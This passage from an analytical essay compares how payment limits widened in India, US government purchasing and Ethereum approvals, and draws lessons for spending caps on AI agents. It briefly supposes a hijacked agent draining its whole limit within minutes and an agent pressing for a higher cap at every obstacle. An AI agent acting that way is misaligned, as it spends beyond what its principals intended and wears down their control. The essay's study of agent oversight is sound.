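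Newer payment methods reduce the problem. Permit2, for example, lets a user sign a separate permission for each transfer. However, *Signed but Unbound* (You, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) points out that the user must first approve the Permit2 contract itself, usually for an unlimited amount. This replaces many broad permissions with one, which is an improvement only as long as that contract is sound and nobody tricks the user into signing something harmful.

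The other method avoids allowances. In the most common form of x402, a protocol for paying web services, the payer signs an authorisation for one exact amount to one recipient, valid for a limited time. In a sample of 26,653 such authorisations, You et al. found that 98.7% used a route open to anyone who obtained the signature. Even then, the money could go only to the named recipient, and only once.

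A signature costs the payer nothing, because another company submits the payment and covers the fee. Once renewing a permission became free, developers had less reason to ask for an unlimited one. This suggests that people and companies choose loose limits partly because tight ones are expensive to renew, which is encouraging for anyone who wants tight limits on agents. But if an agent's software can sign any number of payments, setting an exact amount for each one does not limit the total.

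### What came before each change

| Limit | What happened | What came before | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| India's general ceiling, 2022 | It tripled | Requests for larger payments | The central bank |
| India's ceiling for three categories, 2023 | It rose almost sevenfold | Earlier requests that included insurance premiums | The central bank |
| US threshold, 2006 and 2015 | It rose by less than prices | A law requiring regular adjustments | Regulators, under that law |
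| US threshold, 2020 | It nearly tripled | A provision in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2018 | Congress; regulators put the change into effect |
| US limits for construction and covered services | They stayed the same | A law that excludes them from adjustment | Congress |
| US government cards, 2025 | They fell to $1 at many agencies | A new administration's campaign against waste | Agency heads and the president |
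| Ethereum allowances | Most never had a real limit | Fees for every new approval | App developers, through their defaults |

People who wanted to make or collect larger payments asked for a higher limit before India's 2022 increase, and similar requests accompanied the American increase in 2025. Neither the Indian accounts nor the American rule mentions a study showing that the old limit was stricter than safety required, or that the new one would cause few losses. The arguments were about convenience, burden and inflation, which are legitimate reasons but would equally support another increase a few years later.

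Losses had less influence than one might expect. Thefts of about $180 million did not end unlimited approvals on Ethereum, probably because the developers who chose the defaults didn't bear the losses and nobody had the authority to overrule all of them. The American cuts came without any published figure for losses on the cards. They happened because somebody above the cardholders wanted lower spending and could impose it at once.

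Complaints worked only when they reached someone able and willing to act on them. India's central bank granted its stakeholders' requests. When employees found the $1 limit burdensome, GSA called their attitude "disappointing". Requests to raise the construction limit failed because the officials who received them had no power to change it. In a household, the person who complains about a refused order can often raise the cap themselves, so the Indian case is probably the better guide.

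### What these cases can and cannot predict

Given these cases, some principals will likely loosen their agents' limits for reasons unrelated to how well the agents perform. In India and in American emergency purchasing, much of the change came through special categories. A household's general cap could likewise stay at $100 for years while most of the agent's spending happened under exceptions. A useful record of how limits widen would therefore include new shops, purposes and expiry dates, along with dollar amounts corrected for inflation.

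These three schemes can't tell us the probability that a limit will change, because they are too few and were chosen for their good records. Changes produce circulars, rules and news reports, whereas a limit that works unchanged for 20 years leaves little documentation. A parent who gave a teenager a prepaid card with $50 a month and never changed the amount doesn't appear in any database. The selection may therefore make limits look less stable than they are. The construction threshold is easy to find mainly because it is in the same regulation as one that changed repeatedly.

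Scale also matters, because the Reserve Bank and the American authorities set one figure for many people with different needs, and someone always finds it too low. A household sets its own limit and may be content with it. But it can also raise that limit as soon as an order fails, without having to publish a proposal, invite comments or wait for a five-yearly review. Measures such as expiry dates and waiting periods would have to provide that delay.

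The largest difference is who spends the money. GSA trains its cardholders and can dismiss them for misuse, but the threat of dismissal doesn't deter an agent. A hijacked agent can also use up its whole limit within minutes, so a loose limit is more dangerous for an agent than for an employee. An agent can request a higher cap every time it meets an obstacle, without the embarrassment that might stop an employee from asking again. But an agent's payments can leave a more complete record than paper receipts, and software can check each payment before it goes through.

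Ethereum is the closest case to agents because software does the spending once a person has approved it. Most users accepted an unlimited allowance on the first screen they saw, rather than widening their limits gradually after years of small inconveniences. Experienced users of Claude Code confirm less than new ones, which fits an explanation based on growing trust, but the Ethereum case suggests that the starting default matters too. Automation did not make approvals more careful. imToken's *A Top MEV Bot Was Drained of $7.5M* describes how a program that trades automatically on the order of blockchain transactions lost that sum through approvals.
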